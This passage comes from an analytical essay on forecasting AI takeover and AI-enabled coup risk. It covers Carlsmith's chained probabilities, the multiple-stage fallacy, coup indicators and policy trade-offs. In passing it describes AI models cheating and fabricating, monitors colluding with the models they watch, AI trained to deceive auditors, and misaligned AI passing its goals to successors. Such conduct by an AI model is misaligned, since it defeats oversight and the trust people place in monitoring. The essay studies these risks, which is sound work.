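The best-known calculation of this kind concerns AI takeover. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
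| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making a version that would seek power but looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, so the original numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The argument about the method applies to any chain of steps, including the formula for P.

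In an early 2016 post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the usual mistakes in such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, or about 2 per cent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

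Silver's mistake was probably treating dependent steps as independent. A candidate who gets through four steps in a row that the forecaster gave even odds probably has an advantage the forecaster missed, and that advantage will also help with the next two. Yudkowsky adds that people rarely adjust enough even when they know this, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it.

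The same error can affect P. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at managing AI. In the competent world, H is 95 per cent and the holder's chance of meeting the standard is 65 per cent. In the incompetent world, the figures are 65 and 22 per cent. An estimator who averages each pair and multiplies the averages gets 0.80 × 0.435, or 35 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.95 × 0.65 and 0.65 × 0.22, which is 38 per cent. The first method gives too low a figure because it ignores that, if humans keep control, they are more likely to be living in the competent world.

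People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give every step 50 per cent, a chain of three steps comes to 12.5 per cent and a chain of six to 1.6 per cent, so the number of steps partly determines the answer. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters worked through Carlsmith's six steps. Their median answers for the steps multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but the panel's estimate for the whole chain was 1 per cent. Part of the gap arises because multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the products.

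Nate Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He uses a version with only three steps and gives them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 or so. Most of that gap comes from a real disagreement about AI, but Soares thinks long chains also make high answers feel immodest.

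Choosing middling probabilities for each step makes the final outcome look unlikely, because the probabilities are multiplied. That outcome is a catastrophe in Carlsmith's estimate and success in the formula for P. Splitting t into w, d and r, as the sections on companies and governments did, adds more steps where this can happen.

Soares recommends comparing a chain of steps towards catastrophe with a chain of steps towards survival. For a lone company, an estimator could judge the chance of failure separately from the chance of success. Failure would require the company's leaders to refuse correction, and either nobody to notice or nobody to be able to force a change. If the estimates for success and failure add up to 70 per cent, at least one of them is too low. Carlsmith agrees that the comparison is useful but replies that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, such as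 winning the lottery while being struck by lightning.

Carlsmith is right about that, and the critics' examples show careless multiplication more than a fault in the method. One reader of Yudkowsky's post, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into steps all the time.

A chain can also leave out routes to the same result. Carlsmith treats the 5 per cent as a lower bound and would add a point or two, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps. The estimate of P has similar gaps. A company might hand its AI to an accountable public body, or plotters might quarrel and allow elections. These futures should be counted in t and u, but someone picturing one firm in charge for ten years can easily overlook them. If including them turned one in ten of the failures in which humans keep control into successes, P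 would rise from 35 to 39 per cent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which small overestimates for each of many routes add up and can make almost any outcome seem likely. For example, an estimator who lists ten ways to seize control and gives each 5 per cent gets 50 per cent by adding them up. If the right figure for each was 2 per cent, the total should have been at most 20 per cent.

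### Giving a range

The example's result is exactly 34.85 per cent, but the decimals are meaningless because the inputs are guesses. A range shows how much the guesses matter. To find one, the estimator chooses a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each input, with about a one in ten chance that the truth is worse than the pessimistic value and the same chance that it is better than the optimistic one. The estimator then recalculates P with each value in turn, keeping the other inputs at their original values.

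| Input | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 60% | 90% | 26% to 39% |
| t, rivals in balance | 40% | 75% | 27% to 41% |
| t, government-led project | 20% | 55% | 31% to 39% |
| t, one company | 20% | 50% | 34% to 36% |
| s, for rivals, government and company | 15%, 40%, 50% | 2%, 7%, 10% | 31% to 37% |
| u | 1% | 20% | 34% to 36% |

Using every pessimistic value gives 14 per cent, and using every optimistic value gives 56. That range is too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme. If the rows are independent, the estimator can square the fall in P from each row, add the squares and take the square root, then do the same for the rises. This gives about 22 to 44 per cent. The rows are not fully independent, because weak courts would lower several values of t and raise s, so "roughly 20 to 45 per cent" is a fair summary. The shares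 p are also uncertain, which would widen the range a little more.

A computer can do this more thoroughly by drawing thousands of random values for each input. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* rebuilt Carlsmith's calculation with this method, using a spread of probabilities for each step instead of a single number. It also modelled disagreement between experts, because two specialists on AI risk may give 15 and 80 per cent for the same event.

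Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to give the model and outside considerations, such as the poor record of long-range predictions, equal weight. An estimator who got 35 per cent from the formula and had an overall guess of 45 per cent would then report 40 per cent. That seems sensible here, because the formula describes a future unlike anything its users have seen.

A range also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that a single number doesn't show. One person may think there is a 20 per cent chance of losing control whatever we learn about alignment. Another may think alignment is either easy, with a 1 per cent chance of losing control, or hard, with a 39 per cent chance, and have no idea which. Both should set H at 80 per cent today. But research could soon raise the second person's H to 99 per cent and P to 43 per cent, or lower them to 61 and 27 per cent.

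*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates on AI catastrophe, focuses on such uncertainty. Its best estimate of the risk is about 1.6 per cent, but Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of ten or more. Bates therefore prefers to report that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. The average is still the right number for a bet made now, while the spread shows how much the estimator could gain by waiting for better information.

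### Revising the estimate when news arrives

The standard way to revise a probability is to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the news would be if one answer were true than if the other were. Suppose an AI company dismisses safety staff in disputed circumstances, as OpenAI did in October 2026. An estimator might guess that 20 out of 100 trustworthy companies would do this, and 40 out of 100 untrustworthy ones. The news is then twice as likely if the company is untrustworthy.

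The company's t was 35 per cent, or odds of 35 to 65. The news halves those odds to 17.5 to 65, which lowers t to 17.5 ÷ (17.5 + 65), or about 21 per cent. P drops only from 35 to 34 per cent, because a lone company holds control in just 15 per cent of the futures in which humans keep it. News about a company matters more as its lead grows. If this company were already certain to be the sole holder, the same news would lower P from 23 to 15 per cent.

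Evidence that applies to every holder matters even more. Suppose investigators found that courts and legislators could rarely obtain usable records of what an AI had done, whoever ran it. If that finding were twice as likely in a world where power structures cannot be corrected as in one where they can, every t would fall and P would drop to about 24 per cent.

The guesses about the 200 companies can be wrong, but making them forces the estimator to consider innocent explanations. Ten articles about one dismissal count as one piece of evidence. If a second dismissal follows, the estimator should ask how surprising it is given the first, since both may come from the same policy.

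A year without a public scandal is also evidence that a company is trustworthy, though usually weak evidence. If 90 per cent of trustworthy companies and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones would get through a year without a scandal, such a year raises t from 35 to about 38 per cent. The evidence would be stronger if evaluators had full access and would have published anything bad they found.

### Signs worth watching

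In an interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Tom Davidson suggested several signs of an AI-enabled coup to watch for, though he doubted that he had a very good answer. The table lists these signs and adds the inputs that each one should change.

| Indicator | Change to watch for | Effect on the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best AI and that of other companies or open models | Wider | Raises p for a single holder, and raises s |
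| Sharing of powerful AI with the public, political parties and several public bodies | More | Lowers s, and raises d |
| Revenue and net worth of individual AI companies | More concentrated | Raises p for one company, and lowers r |
| Automation of the government and army | Faster than the safeguards | Raises s for governments |
| Safeguards against AI breaking the law or helping an illegitimate seizure | Stronger | Lowers s |
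| Courts' and legislators' knowledge of how companies and the executive use dangerous AI | Better | Raises d, and lowers s |
| Elections, civil society and press freedom | Weaker | Lowers r, and raises s |
| Censorship and surveillance | More | Lowers d and r |

Some indicators mean little without others. Rapid automation of an army could be safe if several people had to approve every large order, while slow automation could be dangerous if the army's few robots guarded the capital and obeyed one man. A narrow gap between companies lowers s, but it could also make them race harder and be less careful, which would lower H.

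In 2025 Davidson expected most of these indicators to get worse by default. If an estimator agrees, their estimate of P already includes this decline, so P should fall only if the indicators get worse faster than expected. It should rise if they get worse more slowly.

His list is about coups, so we need separate indicators for H. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, suggests one. Today's models cheat, disobey and make things up, but these failures are usually related to the task they were given, and the models do not appear to pursue a hidden, unrelated goal together. While that remains true, people can use one AI to monitor another, and adding monitors catches more failures. If monitors began to collude with the models they watch, much of this protection would disappear and H should fall sharply. Barak admits that such schemes will become harder to detect as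 models improve, and recommends monitoring throughout training to catch them early.

### Finding informative questions

General indicators are easier to use as questions with a date and a clear answer. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method for finding good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would change their estimate a lot. Interviewees could then add events that would matter if an earlier one had happened, so the questions formed a tree.

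The researchers wrote 75 precise questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. A question's value depends on both the event's probability and how much the outcome would change the forecaster's beliefs. On average, a forecaster learns little from a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or about a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

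A simplified calculation shows how this works for P. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 US law will let outside auditors check who can alter a leading model's training. The estimator would raise P from 35 to 42 per cent if it did, and lower it to 33.25 per cent if it did not. The average change is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1.75, or 2.8 points. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that would cut P to 5 per cent, and that P would rise by 0.3 of a point if the event didn't happen. The average change is 0.6 of a point, so the question about auditors is more useful than the one about this event.

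The revised estimates under the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is, must also average to the present estimate. Here, 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 33.25 = 35. An estimator who would lower P after either answer should lower it now.

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of the best, which is directly about control, is whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will do something such as stop at least 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for more than a year.

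Such an event could move P in either direction. It would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if it happened. When one reader expressed surprise at this, the Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and colleagues did the work, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question in that tree. In another project, worried forecasters expected the risk of extinction to fall after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage, because they thought society would respond. A failed coup that used AI could likewise move s in either direction, and the estimator would have to watch what the legislature did next.

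The method takes a lot of work, the samples were small, and it measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. People with different views need different questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI cared most about progress in alignment, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A tree for P should therefore include questions from people who trust governments and from people who don't.

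### Policies that change several inputs

Few policies change only one variable in the formula, and a policy that prevents one disaster can make another more likely. Barak describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Fear of terrorists or runaway AI is a reason to restrict the best models to a few trusted users, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to make them widely available.

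The worked example can show how this affects P. Suppose a government merges most AI development into one project. Less racing raises H from 80 to 90 per cent, but the project's s rises from 20 to 30 per cent. In the futures in which humans keep control, the holder is the project in 85 per cent, rivals in balance in 10 per cent and a lone company in 5 per cent. Suppose instead that companies release their best AI widely. H falls from 80 to 70 per cent because more people can misuse the models or remove their safeguards, but s for rivals falls to 3 per cent. The holder is then rivals in balance in 80 per cent of the futures in which humans keep control, a government-led project in 15 per cent and a lone company in 5 per cent. All other inputs stay as they were for each standard.

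| Policy | H | P by the middle standard | P by the low standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 35% | 69% |
| One government-led project | 90% | 28% | 74% |
| Wide release | 70% | 37% | 62% |

The two standards rank the policies in opposite orders. Someone who mainly wants to avoid atrocities and permanent tyranny should prefer the single project, and someone who insists on accountability should prefer wide release, even if the two agree on every input. Under the middle standard, the single project does worse than no change even if it removes all risk of losing control, because P is then only 31 per cent. It does better if the government also becomes easier to correct, since raising its t from 35 to 60 per cent brings P to 41 per cent. Wide release does better than no change only if H is above about 66 per cent.

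Barak leans toward distribution, for a reason close to the middle standard. In Barak's view, a future under a small unelected group is bad even if everybody is well off. Barak would keep safety restrictions but limit them to specific, measurable risks. Barak argues that companies that trust a model enough to let it do military work or train its successor should also be able to make it safe for the public, and that millions of users would notice failures that a closed project might miss. The last point is persuasive for ordinary faults but weaker for help with biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. Barak has ties to OpenAI, which earns money from wide release, although the essay gives only Barak's own views.

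A pause in AI development is also hard to place on this scale. It could raise H by giving alignment research time to catch up. But Barak warns that it could entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that already had the bomb. He also warns that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power. A pause that came with open research and wide access to existing models would carry less risk of concentrating power.

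Some policies improve several inputs at once. Davidson has argued in an online discussion that measures against coups usually reduce the risk of AI takeover as well. Audits can find a model's loyalty to a chief executive as well as a goal that nobody intended. Security that stops insiders from altering a model also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its goals to its successor. Someone attempting a coup would also be likely to do reckless things, such as training AI to deceive auditors, deploying it hastily in the army, or following its plans without understanding them. If winning the AI race cannot make anybody a dictator, companies and states have less reason to hurry.

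He makes an exception for a single centralised project, which he guesses would lower the risk of misaligned AI but raise the risk of a coup. He is also less sure about transparency, because someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might not want its rivals to see what it was doing, though he would not trust any company that much himself.

Suppose independent audits raised H from 80 to 85 per cent and halved every s. P would rise from 35 to 39 per cent. If the auditors also reported to courts and legislators who could act on the findings, and this raised every t by 10 percentage points, P would reach 47 per cent. About two-thirds of the total gain would come from reporting to people who can act.
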